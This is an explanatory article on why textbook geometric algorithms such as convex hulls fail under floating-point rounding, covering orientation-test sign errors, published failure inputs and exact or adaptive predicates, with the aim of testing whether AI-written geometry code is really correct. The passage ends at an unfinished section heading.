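# Testing AI-written code with numerically fragile geometric algorithms

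## Why correct geometry becomes incorrect code

Computational geometry is the branch of computer science that studies methods for solving problems about points, lines, polygons and other shapes. A standard problem is finding the convex hull of a set of points in the plane, which is the smallest convex polygon that contains them all, roughly the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Mapping systems, computer-aided design (CAD) and engineering simulation rely on such methods. Many are short and were proved correct decades ago. But a program that follows such a method line by line can still return a badly wrong answer, because computers round the numbers they work with, and a rounding error can flip a yes-or-no decision that the rest of the program depends on.

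People who receive AI-written code usually read it and run some tests. The most common kind is the *unit test*, a small program that runs one function on a fixed input and compares the output with an expected one. Any test needs an *oracle*, the source of the right answer or the verdict. In a unit test, the oracle is usually an expected output that someone typed in. Code that resembles the textbook and works on typical inputs tends to pass both the reading and the tests, so a fragile geometric program can pass both and still be wrong.

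### Exact numbers on paper, rounded numbers in the machine

Textbook geometric algorithms assume an idealised computer called the *real RAM* (random-access machine), which Michael Shamos formulated in his 1978 doctoral thesis. *Towards robust inexact geometric computation* (Smith, 2009) explains that this model assumes the machine stores and computes real numbers exactly and completes each arithmetic operation within a fixed time, whatever the numbers. No physical computer satisfies both assumptions. A program that uses ordinary machine numbers can't store and compute all real numbers exactly, and one that computes exactly has no fixed time limit per operation, because longer numbers take longer to multiply.

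Most programs use *doubles*, the standard 64-bit floating-point numbers. *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations* (Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2006) describes their form as ±m × 2^e, where m is a binary number with a leading 1 and 52 digits after the point. This gives 53 significant binary digits, or about sixteen decimal digits. After every addition, subtraction or multiplication, the machine rounds the exact result to the nearest double. The error is at most about one part in 9 × 10^15, which is negligible for most purposes.

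### The orientation test

A geometric program does two kinds of numerical work. A *construction* computes a new object, such as the point where two lines cross. A *predicate* tests a condition, such as whether a point lies on a line, and the program branches on the result. Li, Pion and Yap (2004), in *Recent Progress in Exact Geometric Computation*, call predicates "especially critical" because they determine how the objects relate to one another.

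The predicate that matters most here is the *orientation test*. Given three points p, q and r, it tells whether someone walking from p to q and then on to r turns left, turns right or keeps to one line. To derive a formula, suppose first that q lies to the right of p on the page, so that a left turn means r is above the line through p and q. At the horizontal position of r, that line has height

py + (qy − py)(rx − px) / (qx − px).

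So r is above the line exactly when ry − py is greater than (qy − py)(rx − px) / (qx − px). Multiplying both sides by the positive number qx − px removes the division and leaves the condition that

(qx − px)(ry − py) − (qy − py)(rx − px)

is positive. If q lies to the left of p, a left turn means r is below the line, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality as well, so the condition comes out the same. It also holds when the line is vertical. A positive value therefore means a left turn, a negative value a right turn, and zero means that the three points lie on one line. (The value is also twice the area of the triangle pqr, with a sign attached.)

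In most programming languages this test is one line of code, with four differences, two products and a final subtraction. Kettner and colleagues call this the "obvious way" to write it. A reviewer who compares that line with a textbook will find no mistake.

### A sign error worked by hand

The same thing happens with three-digit arithmetic, which is easier to follow on paper than sixteen-digit arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and rounds to the nearest such number after every operation. It can store the points p = (0.49, 0.51), q = (12.1, 12.1) and r = (121, 121) exactly, so any error must come from the calculation.

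| Step | Exact | Three-digit machine |
|---|---|---|
| qx − px | 11.61 | 11.61 → 11.6 |
| ry − py | 120.49 | 120.49 → 120 |
| qy − py | 11.59 | 11.59 → 11.6 |
| rx − px | 120.51 | 120.51 → 121 |
| (qx − px)(ry − py) | 1398.8889 | 11.6 × 120 = 1392 → 1390 |
| (qy − py)(rx − px) | 1396.7109 | 11.6 × 121 = 1403.6 → 1400 |
| Difference | +2.178 | 1390 − 1400 = −10 |

The true answer is a left turn, but the machine reports a right turn. Each rounding in the table is off by less than half of one per cent. However, the two products are nearly equal, with a true difference of 2.178, and at three significant digits numbers of this size are 10 apart. The sign of the result therefore depends on which way the earlier roundings went. Teillaud's lecture slides, *Robustness*, include a similar two-digit example in which an exact value of +112 comes out as −1000.

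The program can give all three possible answers for the same triangle, depending on which point it starts from. If going from p to q to r is a left turn, so is going from q to r to p or from r to p to q, so the three calculations should agree. On the three-digit machine, the order p, q, r gives −10, a right turn. Starting from q gives −1260 + 1260 = 0, which means the points lie on one line. Starting from r gives 13,200 − 13,100 = +100, a left turn, which happens to be correct.

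Doubles would handle these points correctly. Near 1400, neighbouring doubles are about 2 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so the sign is in doubt only when the true difference is roughly that small. The extra digits make the region where the sign can be wrong much narrower but do not remove it.

Kettner and colleagues list three ways in which the computed sign can differ from the true one. Each can occur on the three-digit machine:

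| Sign error | p, q, r | Exact value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to zero: a real turn becomes "on one line" | (5.00, 5.01), (7.33, 7.33), (9.99, 9.99) | +0.0266 | 0 |
| Perturbed zero: points on one line become a turn | (0.49, 0.98), (12.1, 24.2), (121, 242) | 0 | −10 |
| Sign inversion: a left turn becomes a right turn, or the reverse | (0.49, 0.51), (12.1, 12.1), (121, 121) | +2.178 | −10 |

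One experiment with doubles fixed q = (12, 12) and r = (24, 24), moved p through a 256 by 256 grid of neighbouring doubles starting at (0.5, 0.5), and recorded the computed sign at each position. The result was a ragged pattern of blocks instead of the expected fairly straight band of zeros along the diagonal, and some points on the left of the line were classified as lying on the right and vice versa. The blocks appear because doubles near 12 are sixteen times more widely spaced than doubles just above 0.5. Subtracting px from 12 therefore discards the last four binary digits of px, so sixteen neighbouring positions of p give the same difference. Subtracting from 24 gives the same difference for thirty-two positions. With less tidy coordinates for q and r, some isolated points almost 100 grid steps from the diagonal were classified as lying on the line. Repeating the calculation on hardware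 that keeps 64 binary digits instead of 53 arguably reduced the number of misclassified points, but the pattern stayed ragged.

Sign inversion can occur only when a subtraction of coordinates is inexact. By a theorem of Sterbenz, subtracting two floating-point numbers is exact when neither is more than twice the other. If all the coordinates are that close together, the four differences are exact and only the two products need rounding. Rounding can make two different products equal, but it never swaps their order, and it leaves equal products equal. The only possible mistake is then a result of zero when the true value is nonzero, as in the top row of the table, where every coordinate lies between 5 and 10. A test suite with all its coordinates between 1 and 2 could therefore never trigger a sign inversion in this formula, however many cases it contained. Kettner and colleagues drew their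 examples from a wider range for this reason.

### Coincidences are ordinary

All of these errors occur only when three points lie exactly or very nearly on one line. An input is *degenerate* if it contains an exact coincidence, such as three points on a line, two equal points, or four points on a common circle. It is *near-degenerate* if it is so close to a coincidence that rounding can change the sign of a predicate. Textbooks often exclude such cases by assuming that the input is in *general position*. For points in the plane, Langetepe and Zachmann define this to mean that no three lie on a line and no four on a circle.

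Real inputs often contain exact coincidences, such as several points on one line. The mathematical excuse for ignoring these cases is that they have probability zero, but this assumes points drawn at random from a continuous range. Pouget, in *Robustness issues in computational geometry*, points out that degeneracies are often there by design, since objects in contact are tangent and an architect could hardly avoid putting four points in one plane. Preparata's short 1996 note, *Robustness in Geometric Algorithms*, adds that real data often sit on a coarse grid, which makes collinear points likely.

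Storing a degenerate input can also turn it into a near-degenerate one, as the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lecture notes *A First Implementation* observe. The points (0, 0), (0.1, 0.3) and (1, 3) lie on one line, but neither 0.1 nor 0.3 has a finite binary expansion. The nearest double to 0.1 is slightly too large and the nearest to 0.3 slightly too small, so the stored points make a minute left turn. The usual convention in exact computation, which Yap (1997) sets out in *Robust Geometric Computation*, is to treat the stored input as exact, so "left turn" is the correct answer. Without some such convention, nobody could say whether a program's answer on a hard case was wrong.

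### Why a wrong sign is worse than a small error

Programmers expect rounding errors and mostly tolerate them, as when a program reports a distance as 4.9999999999999991 instead of 5. Yap calls such errors benign and reserves "catastrophic" for geometric results that are qualitatively different from the true answer or that put the program in an inconsistent state. He explains that a geometric computation has a numerical part, such as coordinates, and a combinatorial part, such as the ordered list of a polygon's corners. A coordinate with a small error is still nearly right, but there is no comparable sense in which a list of corners can be slightly wrong.

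At each predicate, a geometric program branches on whether a computed value is negative, zero or positive, and the sequence of branches determines the combinatorial part of the output. If rounding gives the wrong sign, the program continues from a false assumption. For example, a convex hull program that wrongly places a point inside the current polygon will discard it, and later steps do not check whether it should be restored. The resulting error may be as large as the distance from that point to the polygon, regardless of the size of the rounding error.

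Not every wrong sign does harm. Li and colleagues note that numerical errors are sometimes equivalent to small changes in the input. If all the computed answers are correct for slightly shifted points, the output is nearly right too. The errors are serious when the answers fit no possible set of points, like the three contradictory answers for one triangle above. The proof that the algorithm works assumes this cannot happen, so we can't use it to predict what the program will do next.

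Preparata concludes that predicates (he calls them "tests") need complete accuracy, while constructions can tolerate some error if it is smaller than the resolution the application requires. This seems right, but programs often feed constructed points back into predicates. In an example that Smith takes from lecture notes by Mehlhorn and Yap, a program computes the point where two lines cross and then checks whether that point lies on either line. With floating-point numbers, the answer will often be no.

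Errors in constructions can also build up. Hoffmann (1988), in *The Problem of Accuracy and Robustness in Geometric Computation*, repeats an experiment by Dobkin and Silver. It starts with a pentagon and draws its diagonals, which enclose a smaller pentagon. Repeating this step several times, then extending the sides outwards the same number of times, should restore the original exactly. Hoffmann used single precision, which has fewer digits than a double, and a pentagon about one unit across with two corners little more than a thousandth of a unit apart. After three steps in and three steps out, the result was off by about 2 units.

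Failures of this kind have occurred in working software. Smith worked on a process-plant CAD system that built engineering drawings from thousands of operations combining solid shapes. In an early version, one failed operation could make an item, possibly a large one, disappear from the drawing. Users lost time looking for such errors and risked missing them. A missing vessel on a crowded drawing is a *silent failure*, a wrong output produced without a crash, hang or warning.

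### Forty years of known trouble

The literature on these failures goes back to the 1980s. Kettner and colleagues single out a 1985 paper by Forrest as seminal. It addresses the seemingly simple problem of deciding whether a point lies inside a polygon. Hoffmann's report followed in 1988, and a version appeared in the magazine *Computer* as *The problems of accuracy and robustness in geometric computation* (1989). In the 1988 report, he wrote that implementations of "virtually all geometric algorithms" fail on certain correct inputs. He also described how a program can contradict itself. To decide whether a corner u of one solid coincides with a corner v of another, it might measure the distance from u to each plane that meets at v and accept the match if every distance is below some tolerance. Swapping u and v can then give the opposite answer. A 1989 Bell Labs abstract, *A Robust and Stable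 2D Triangulation Algorithm*, opens with the question "Can geometric algorithms be implemented using floating point arithmetic?"

By 1997 Yap had described a general remedy, which is to make every branching decision without error and let the remaining numbers be approximate. In 2004 Li and colleagues reported a consensus that this had essentially settled the matter, "in theory if not in practice", for a large class of problems, including convex hulls.

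A panel at the 1998 SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference, quoted by Smith, said that academics and practitioners alike had "publicly swept under the rug" most of the problems with floating-point geometry. Kettner and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the ways floating-point geometry fails were still not common knowledge, and that students and implementers underestimated them. Most people would therefore still write the obvious program, and most reviewers would accept it, although specialists know that it can fail and can compute the correct answer.

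An AI system that learned to program from what people have written may well produce the obvious program too, along with a few sensible tests that it passes. Or it may have learned to avoid the numerical problem. The question is whether we can use small geometric tasks like these to distinguish the two cases, and so find AI-written code that looks right and passes its tests but is wrong.

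## How a simple convex hull program fails

The paper by Kettner and colleagues, which also supplied the three kinds of sign error described earlier, is the fullest record of these failures. A first version appeared at a conference in 2004. The full version has a manuscript dating from 2006 and appeared in a journal in 2008. Kettner and colleagues wrote two short convex hull programs in C++ that are correct with exact arithmetic, and looked for inputs on which the programs fail with doubles. They published the code and all the coordinates, so anyone with a standard machine can reproduce the failures.

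### The algorithm and what it takes for granted

The *incremental algorithm* builds the hull by adding one point at a time. It keeps the corners of the current hull in a circular list, in counterclockwise order, so the inside is always on the left of someone walking along an edge. A point r *sees* an edge if it lies to the right of it, which means that the orientation test for the start of the edge, its end and r gives a negative value. If the value is negative or zero, r sees the edge *weakly*. The algorithm then runs as follows:

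1. Store three points that do not lie on one line as a counterclockwise triangle.
2. Take the next point r and test it against the edges until one turns out to be visible. If r sees no edge, discard it.
3. If r does see an edge, walk counterclockwise from that edge until you reach one that r does not see even weakly. Do the same clockwise.
4. Remove the corners between the weakly visible edges and put r in their place.
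5. Go on to the next point until none are left.

For example, the program might start with the triangle (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and add (4, 4). Only the long edge is visible from this point, so the program inserts the point between that edge's endpoints and gets a square. If the next point is (5, 5), the two edges that meet at (4, 4) are visible from it, so the program replaces (4, 4) with (5, 5).

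The method relies on two facts about convex polygons. Property A is that a point lies outside the polygon exactly when it sees at least one edge. Property B is that the edges an outside point sees weakly form one unbroken chain, and so do the remaining edges. Both are true, and the program never checks them. But it works with computed signs, and these can contradict both properties. Kettner and colleagues list four ways in which this can happen and found an input for each:

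| Failure | What the computed signs amount to | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A point outside the polygon sees no edge | Discards a point that belongs to the hull |
| A2 | A point inside the polygon sees an edge | Adds a false corner, which makes a slight dent |
| B1 | A point outside the polygon sees every edge | Searches forever, crashes or returns nonsense |
| B2 | A point outside the polygon sees edges in separate places | May insert the point at the wrong edge |

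### A corner left out

The input for Failure A1 has nine points. The first four lie almost on the diagonal y = x:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7.3000000000000194 | 24.000000000000068 | 24.00000000000005 | 0.50000000000001621 |
| y | 7.3000000000000167 | 24.000000000000071 | 24.000000000000053 | 0.50000000000001243 |

The other five are (8, 4), (4, 9), (15, 27), (26, 25) and (19, 11).

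The program starts with the very thin triangle p1, p2, p3. The authors adjusted the coordinates until every orientation test on these three points gave the right sign, so the failure does not depend on how a program sets up its first triangle. The program then tests p4 against the three edges:

| Edge | True position of p4 | Computed position |
|---|---|---|
| p1 to p2 | left | left |
| p2 to p3 | left | left |
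| p3 to p1 | right, so p4 sees the edge | left |

For the last edge, the true value of the orientation formula is about −2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula subtracts two products that are both close to 392, where neighbouring doubles are about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so the computed difference must be a multiple of that spacing. The coordinate differences already contain small errors, and the rounded products end up one step apart in the wrong direction. The program gets +5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ and concludes that no edge is visible from p4.

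The program therefore discards p4 and never checks it again. It handles the other five points correctly and adds them all. The true hull has six corners, but the program returns five. The missing corner, near (0.5, 0.5), is about 8 units outside the returned polygon, which is missing about 9% of the true area. The polygon is still convex, does not cross itself, and contains the other eight points, so someone who looked only at the output would have no reason to doubt it.

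An error of 10⁻¹⁴ can do this much damage because the orientation test compares a point with the whole line through an edge, not just the edge. The point p4 is about 10⁻¹⁵ from the line through p3 and p1, but more than 9 units from p1, where the edge ends. In another input, three points lie between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.8) and the fourth has both coordinates near 1.27 × 10³⁰. The program computes zero for two edges and a left turn for the third, so it discards the distant point. Moving that point towards infinity can make the ratio of the true area to the computed area arbitrarily large.

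### A search that never ends

Four points are enough for Failure B1:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 200.0 | 100.0 | −233.33333333333334 | 166.66666666666669 |
| y | 49.200000000000003 | 49.600000000000001 | 50.93333333333333 | 49.333333333333336 |

The first three points form a counterclockwise triangle, and the program gets this right. It then computes a negative value for p4 against each of the three edges. The sign is correct for the edges from p1 to p2 and from p2 to p3, but wrong for the edge from p3 to p1. Together, the three negative signs mean that p4 lies outside all three sides of the triangle, which is impossible.

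In step 3, the published program walks counterclockwise until it finds an edge that is not visible from p4. No such edge exists, so it circles the triangle forever. A variant that deletes corners during the walk would crash or return nonsense, depending on the details. Both are reasonable ways to write this step, and they give the same results on most inputs.

If the machine could store the coordinates exactly, all four points would lie on the line y = 50 − x/250, so the thin triangle exists only because of rounding.

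### Small dents that grow

Failure A2 is easy to produce. If a point lies just inside an edge of any triangle, the computed sign may put it outside. The program then adds the point as a corner, which gives the polygon a dent far too small to see. The dent hardly matters by itself, but the next point may make it worse.

Kettner and colleagues show this with six points. The first four are close to (24, 24), (24, 6), (54.85, 6) and (54.85, 61), and the program finds their hull correctly. The fifth is less than 10⁻¹³ from the first and lies just inside the polygon. The program computes a wrong sign for it and adds it as a corner, which makes a microscopic dent near (24, 24). The sixth point is (6, 6), and the program computes every sign for it correctly. But Property B holds only for convex polygons, and the dent makes this one nonconvex. Two separate groups of edges are visible from (6, 6),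 with a hidden edge between them. The program finds one group and does not look for the other.

The true hull is a triangle with corners near (6, 6), (54.85, 6) and (54.85, 61). The computed outline runs from (6, 6) back to (24, 24), down to (24, 6) and then to the right. This notch removes 162 of the triangle's roughly 1343 square units, or 12%. The outline also crosses itself at a scale too small to see. If the second point is (24, 10) instead of (24, 6), the search finds the other group of visible edges first, and the polygon has a concave stretch elsewhere that is large enough to see.

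In Failure B2, the polygon is a long, thin quadrilateral, and the new point lies just outside one long side. The program wrongly classifies the opposite long side as visible from the point too. It reaches that side first and inserts the point there, so the polygon crosses itself.

Many numerical methods recover from errors like these. The lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics compare the hull program with Jacobi's method, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly improving a guess. For suitable systems, each step multiplies the existing error by at most a fixed factor g < 1. If each step also adds a new error of at most ε, these new errors contribute less than ε/(1 − g) in total, which is 2ε when g = ½. The hull program has no step that shrinks old errors. It does not recheck discarded points, and a false corner distorts the polygon used to test the next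 point.

### Other algorithms

The second program uses *gift wrapping*. It starts at the leftmost point, which must be a corner, and searches all the points for the next corner. It keeps a candidate and replaces it with any point that lies to the right of the line from the current corner to the candidate. The program stops when it returns to the starting point.

With exact signs, the comparison sorts the points by angle around the current corner, so the search always ends at the right next corner. With doubles, the program can miss its starting point and never stop. In one five-point example, it reports the corners p3, p4, p1 and p5 correctly and should then return to p3. Two wrong signs make it choose p4 instead, which is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ from p3. It then reports p4, p1 and p5 again and again, and its output keeps growing. In another example, the computed sign depends on the order of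 the points, as in the three-digit triangle worked out earlier. The program computes the right sign for p1, p2, p3 but a contradictory one for p2, p1, p3, and again it never stops. The authors point out that the search can also take points in the wrong order and still end at the right corner, in which case nobody would notice the error.

Their last example uses a three-dimensional *Delaunay triangulation*, which divides the hull of a set of points into tetrahedra so that no point lies inside the sphere through the corners of any tetrahedron. To add a point, a standard program first finds the tetrahedron that contains it. It starts in some tetrahedron, tests whether the point lies beyond one of the faces and, if so, moves to the neighbour on that side. This walk provably ends if the signs are exact. With doubles, it can circle forever through three tetrahedra that share an edge if the new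 point lies almost on that edge. Kettner and colleagues write in their April 2006 text that such an input is hard to construct by hand but easy to find with a program. Their program generates five random points, checks that they give the right arrangement and computes a sixth point near the shared edge. The walk then loops quite often.

*Another Classroom Example of Robustness Problems in Planar Convex Hull Computation* (Mörig, 2016) gives inputs that cause problems for another planar convex hull algorithm. Mörig writes that replacing exact arithmetic with floating-point arithmetic without further thought "almost inevitably" leads to such problems.

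But how large the errors get depends on the algorithm. Koopman and Scholz (2025), in *Quickhull is Usually Forward Stable*, proved an error bound for Quickhull, a popular method that finds the leftmost and rightmost points, then the point farthest from the line between them, and repeats that last step for each part. If the comparisons are arranged suitably, any point that Quickhull puts on the wrong side of a dividing line is no farther from that line than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest coordinate. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of points. For a million points, their bound is about a thousandth of the largest coordinate, but they expect far smaller errors in practice.

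Starting from the leftmost and rightmost points seems to prevent Failure A1 in Quickhull. The program finds these points by comparing coordinates, which involves no rounding, and every other point lies between them from left to right. So a point can't be close to the first dividing line but far beyond its end, as p4 was. Quickhull's output may still not be convex, which can cause problems for a later program that expects a convex polygon. Koopman and Scholz also mention modified versions of Graham's scan, a close relative of the incremental algorithm, with proven bounds.

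A specialist's claim that "floating-point hulls are close to the true hull" can therefore be right for one program and wrong for another that solves the same problem. In *Experience Report*, a study of scientific software, Beckert, Nestler and colleagues (2018) make the claim generally, writing that in two dimensions the result is "always a valid polygon which is close to the desired result". Kettner and colleagues had set out to refute this belief about the incremental algorithm, and their examples do so.

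### What an observer notices

Mörig sums up the behaviour of the incremental program as "crash, loop forever, or silently compute garbage". For someone who has to decide whether to accept a program, it helps to separate garbage that is visible from garbage that is not:

| What the observer notices | Example |
|---|---|
| Crash | A point seems to see every edge, and the program deletes corners as it searches |
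| Hang | The published program on the same input; gift wrapping that misses its starting point; the walk around three tetrahedra |
| Visible nonsense | The six-point outline with a notch, if someone draws it |
| Silent failure | The polygon without its corner near (0.5, 0.5); dents and crossings too small to see |

Crashes and hangs are the easiest failures to deal with, because the user knows there is no answer. A visible error like the notch is easy to miss unless a person looks at a picture, and it becomes a silent failure if the program passes its polygon straight to another program. The missing corner is worse, because even a picture of the polygon looks fine unless it also shows the input points.

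All of these failures occur only with collinear or nearly collinear points, so a tester whose inputs contain no such points will see none of the four symptoms, no matter how many inputs they run.

### Are the inputs artificial?

One could object that real data don't look like this, because the examples contain points that differ only in the fourteenth decimal place. They were also found by a deliberate search, using the grid pictures described earlier.

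They reply that the inputs must be nearly degenerate for rounding to change a sign, but that such inputs are realistic. Collinear points are common in real data and often become only nearly collinear when stored as doubles, as happened to the four points of Failure B1. Rotating or shifting a drawing afterwards adds more rounding. They also say that larger data sets are more likely to contain a bad triple by chance, and that one failure can ruin the whole computation.

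The Max Planck lecture notes report that the first geometric programs in LEDA, a C++ library of algorithms, all broke on some inputs. The notes also describe a test in which the CAD program Rhino3D computed the intersection of four solids when they were combined in one order but returned an error when they were combined in another, although the two tasks are mathematically the same.

This evidence shows that near-degenerate triples are common and that working software fails on some inputs, but not how often a hull program goes badly wrong on real data. Failure A1 also needs a thin triangle at the start and a distant point in line with it, which is much rarer than three nearly collinear points somewhere in the input. Running a hull program once on survey data may be quite safe. But if the program is supposed to accept any list of doubles, these inputs are valid, and it gives wrong answers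 for them.

### Repairs that do not work

Programmers who see these examples often suggest quick repairs, such as avoiding the thin triangle by starting from a rounder shape, for example the hull of the points with the smallest and largest coordinates. This can't help if all the points are nearly collinear. It also fails on the six-point example, where the polygon is already a broad quadrilateral before anything goes wrong.

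A more common repair is a tolerance, often called *epsilon*. The program checks whether the computed value is below, say, −10⁻¹⁰ instead of below zero, and treats everything between −10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ as zero. Kettner and colleagues repeated their grid experiment with this tolerance. The band of points classified as collinear became wider, but its boundary was as ragged as before. They also warn that the tolerance makes Failure A1 more likely, because more points outside the hull will appear to have no visible edge.

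A small example shows how. Take the triangle (0, 0), (100, 0), (100, 2 × 10⁻¹²) and the new point (−10, 0), which is 10 units outside it. The orientation value of the triangle is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the program accepts it as a proper triangle. For the new point, the values are as follows:

| Edge | Value for (−10, 0) | With tolerance 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (100, 0) | 0 | on the line |
| (100, 0) to (100, 2 × 10⁻¹²) | +2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | not visible |
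| (100, 2 × 10⁻¹²) to (0, 0) | −2 × 10⁻¹¹ | on the line |

The last edge is visible from the point, and ordinary doubles would give the correct negative sign. The tolerance changes the sign to zero, so the program discards the point, which is the failure the tolerance was meant to prevent.

Using more digits helps with some inputs but doesn't prevent these failures. The 64-digit format mentioned earlier would give the right sign for p4 in the nine-point example. But the exact product of two coordinate differences can need more than a hundred digits, so the machine still has to round, and other inputs still go wrong. Kettner and colleagues judged that the extended format remained open to failures like those they had built for doubles. The format also makes the program's behaviour harder to predict. They had to force their program to store every intermediate result as a double, because some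 machines would have used the longer format automatically. Otherwise, the same source code could fail on one machine and work on another.

The formula can also start from a different one of the three points, as in the three-digit example. An error analysis favours the point with the middle x-coordinate, but the paper reports reversed signs with all three choices on one example.

Beckert and colleagues studied a program from materials science that combined all three choices. It computed convex hulls in three dimensions, where the basic test asks on which side of a plane a point lies. In three dimensions, two wrong answers about neighbouring faces can leave a surface that does not even close. Such errors had occurred in practice. The developers therefore made the program calculate each answer three times, starting from a different point of the plane each time, and take the majority. (In the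 plane, the three-digit triangle shows one way this can fail: its three calculations gave three different answers, so there was no majority at all.)

After the developers added this and other workarounds, they observed fewer errors, but nobody knew whether the vote always gave the right answer. Beckert and colleagues looked for a counterexample with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying given logical and arithmetic conditions. They first had to narrow the search considerably by hand, and Z3 then ran for about 100 hours before finding an input on which the majority was wrong. They considered such numbers virtually impossible to find by hand, so a reviewer who read the voting code and tried a few cases would very probably have approved it.

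## What a robust program does instead

A robust program computes the true sign of every predicate, an approach Yap calls *exact geometric computation*. The program then takes the same path through the algorithm as an ideal machine would, so the textbook proof applies again. Tolerances, extra digits and majority votes don't restore the proof, because they all leave some signs wrong.

Finding a number's sign takes less work than computing the number exactly, because any approximation whose error is smaller than the number's magnitude has the right sign. But the simplest method is to do all the arithmetic exactly. Every finite double is a whole number times a power of two, so a rational-number type such as Python's `Fraction` can store it without loss and then add, subtract and multiply without rounding. The orientation test still fits on one line. Exact arithmetic is slow, but that is acceptable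 in a test's reference solution, which has to be easy to check but doesn't have to be fast.

### How many bits the orientation test needs

With whole-number coordinates, we can work out in advance how many bits the calculation needs. If the coordinates are b-bit integers, they come from a range of 2^b consecutive values, so two of them differ by at most 2^b − 1, and a product of two differences is smaller than 2^(2b) in absolute value. Subtracting one product from the other doesn't need an extra bit. The result is, in absolute value, twice the area of the triangle, and a triangle inside a square covers at most half of the square, so the result is also smaller than 2^(2b). With one bit for the sign, 2b + 1 bits are enough for every step.

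A signed 64-bit integer can therefore hold the orientation determinant for 31-bit coordinates but not always for 32-bit ones. For example, the points p = (−2³¹, −2³¹), q = (2³¹ − 1, −2³¹) and r = (2³¹ − 1, 2³¹ − 1) make a left turn, with a determinant of (2³² − 1)² = 2⁶⁴ − 2³³ + 1. In Java, where 64-bit integers wrap around, the 2⁶⁴ is lost and the result is −2³³ + 1, a right turn. The triangle is half of the largest possible square and nowhere near degenerate, so a tester who tries only nearly collinear points would miss the error. Computing the determinant with 128-bit integers avoids it.

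By the same calculation, the obvious formula makes no rounding errors in doubles when the coordinates are 26-bit whole numbers, for example from 0 to 67,108,863, because a double can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³. Tests with small whole-number coordinates therefore can't expose the formula's rounding errors, even if they are full of collinear points.

Doubles in general are harder because their sizes vary so much. Written out in binary, 2³⁰⁰ + 2⁻³⁰⁰ takes 601 bits.

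### Shewchuk's orientation test

*Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates* (Shewchuk, 1996) gives a fast exact test for doubles, and a longer journal version followed in 1997. Shewchuk put the C code, *Routines for Arbitrary Precision Floating-point Arithmetic and Fast Robust Geometric Predicates* (1996), in the public domain. The code extends Fortune and Van Wyk's *floating-point filter*, in which the program first evaluates the ordinary formula and a bound on its error, then uses exact arithmetic only if the bound leaves the sign in doubt.

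The orientation value is L − R, where L = (qx − px)(ry − py) and R = (qy − py)(rx − px). (Shewchuk's code subtracts the third point instead of the first, so it uses this formula when called with q, r, p.) If the computed L and R do not have the same sign, nothing cancels in the subtraction and the sign of the result is correct. Otherwise, the program needs the error bound.

Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻⁵³ for doubles. Computing each of the products L and R takes two subtractions and one multiplication, so the error in each is at most about 3u times its size. The last subtraction can round the result but not change its sign. The sign is therefore certain if the size of the result is at least about 3u × S, where S = |L| + |R|. Shewchuk's exact bound is (3 + 16u)u × S. The 16u term covers products of errors and the rounding in the bound itself.

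On the three-digit machine used earlier, u is 0.005 and the factor comes to 0.0154. The points (0.49, 0.51), (12.1, 12.1) and (121, 121) gave 1390 − 1400 = −10, so S is 2790 and the bound is about 43. Since −10 is well inside the bound, the program must go on to exact arithmetic. Starting from r gave +100, which happened to have the correct sign, but the program can't accept that result either because the bound there is about 405. The filter also catches the missing hull corner, because the computed value for p4 was 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the bound for two products near 392 is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³.

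#### Sums and products without error

The later stages let rounding happen and then recover what it removed. For a sum, Shewchuk uses a method by Knuth. The right-hand column adds 121 and −0.51 on the three-digit machine:

| Step | a = 121, b = −0.51 |
|---|---|
| x = a + b | 120.49 → 120 |
| b′ = x − a | −1 |
| a′ = x − b′ | 121 |
| y = (a − a′) + (b − b′) | 0 + 0.49 = 0.49 |

Here b′ is the part of b that went into x, and y is the amount lost. The sum x + y equals a + b exactly.

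To find the rounding error of a product, a method by Dekker and Veltkamp splits each factor into two halves of at most 26 bits. The halves can be this short because the lower one may be negative. For example, the seven-bit number 1001001 becomes 1010000 minus 111, so each half needs only three bits. The four products of halves fit exactly into doubles, and subtracting them one by one from the rounded product leaves the rounding error.

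The program keeps such results as an *expansion*, an unevaluated sum of doubles whose binary digits do not overlap. The number 2³⁰⁰ + 2⁻³⁰⁰ takes two doubles in this form. The sum has the same sign as its component of largest magnitude.

#### The four stages

On the three-digit machine, the four coordinate differences are 11.6 + 0.01, 120 + 0.49, 11.6 − 0.01 and 121 − 0.49. In each case, the second number is the part that rounding removed. Shewchuk proved his bounds for binary arithmetic, but the same constants with u = 0.005 show how the stages work:

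| Stage | What the program computes | Size needed to accept the sign | Result | Size needed here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L − R in ordinary arithmetic | (3 + 16u)u × S | −10 | 43 |
| B | L − R exactly, but from the rounded differences | (2 + 12u)u × S | −11.6 | 28.7 |
| C | B plus the main corrections for the lost parts | (9 + 64u)u² × S + (3 + 8u)u × size of B | +2.2 | 0.83 |
| D | L − R exactly, with all the lost parts | none | +2.178 | none |

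At stage C, the corrections add up to 11.6 × 0.49 + 120 × 0.01 + 11.6 × 0.49 + 121 × 0.01, or about 13.8. Adding this to −11.6 gives +2.2, which is larger than 0.83, so the program reports a left turn and stops.

The program can also stop at stage B if all four subtractions were exact, because the result is then exact too, whatever its size. This is usual when the points are closer to one another than to the coordinate axes. Each stage reuses the work of earlier ones. Shewchuk goes straight from C to D because changing the last digit of one coordinate of three collinear points typically changes the value by an amount on the scale of u, so a value still in doubt on the scale of u² is almost always exactly zero.

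### Other filters and the cost in speed

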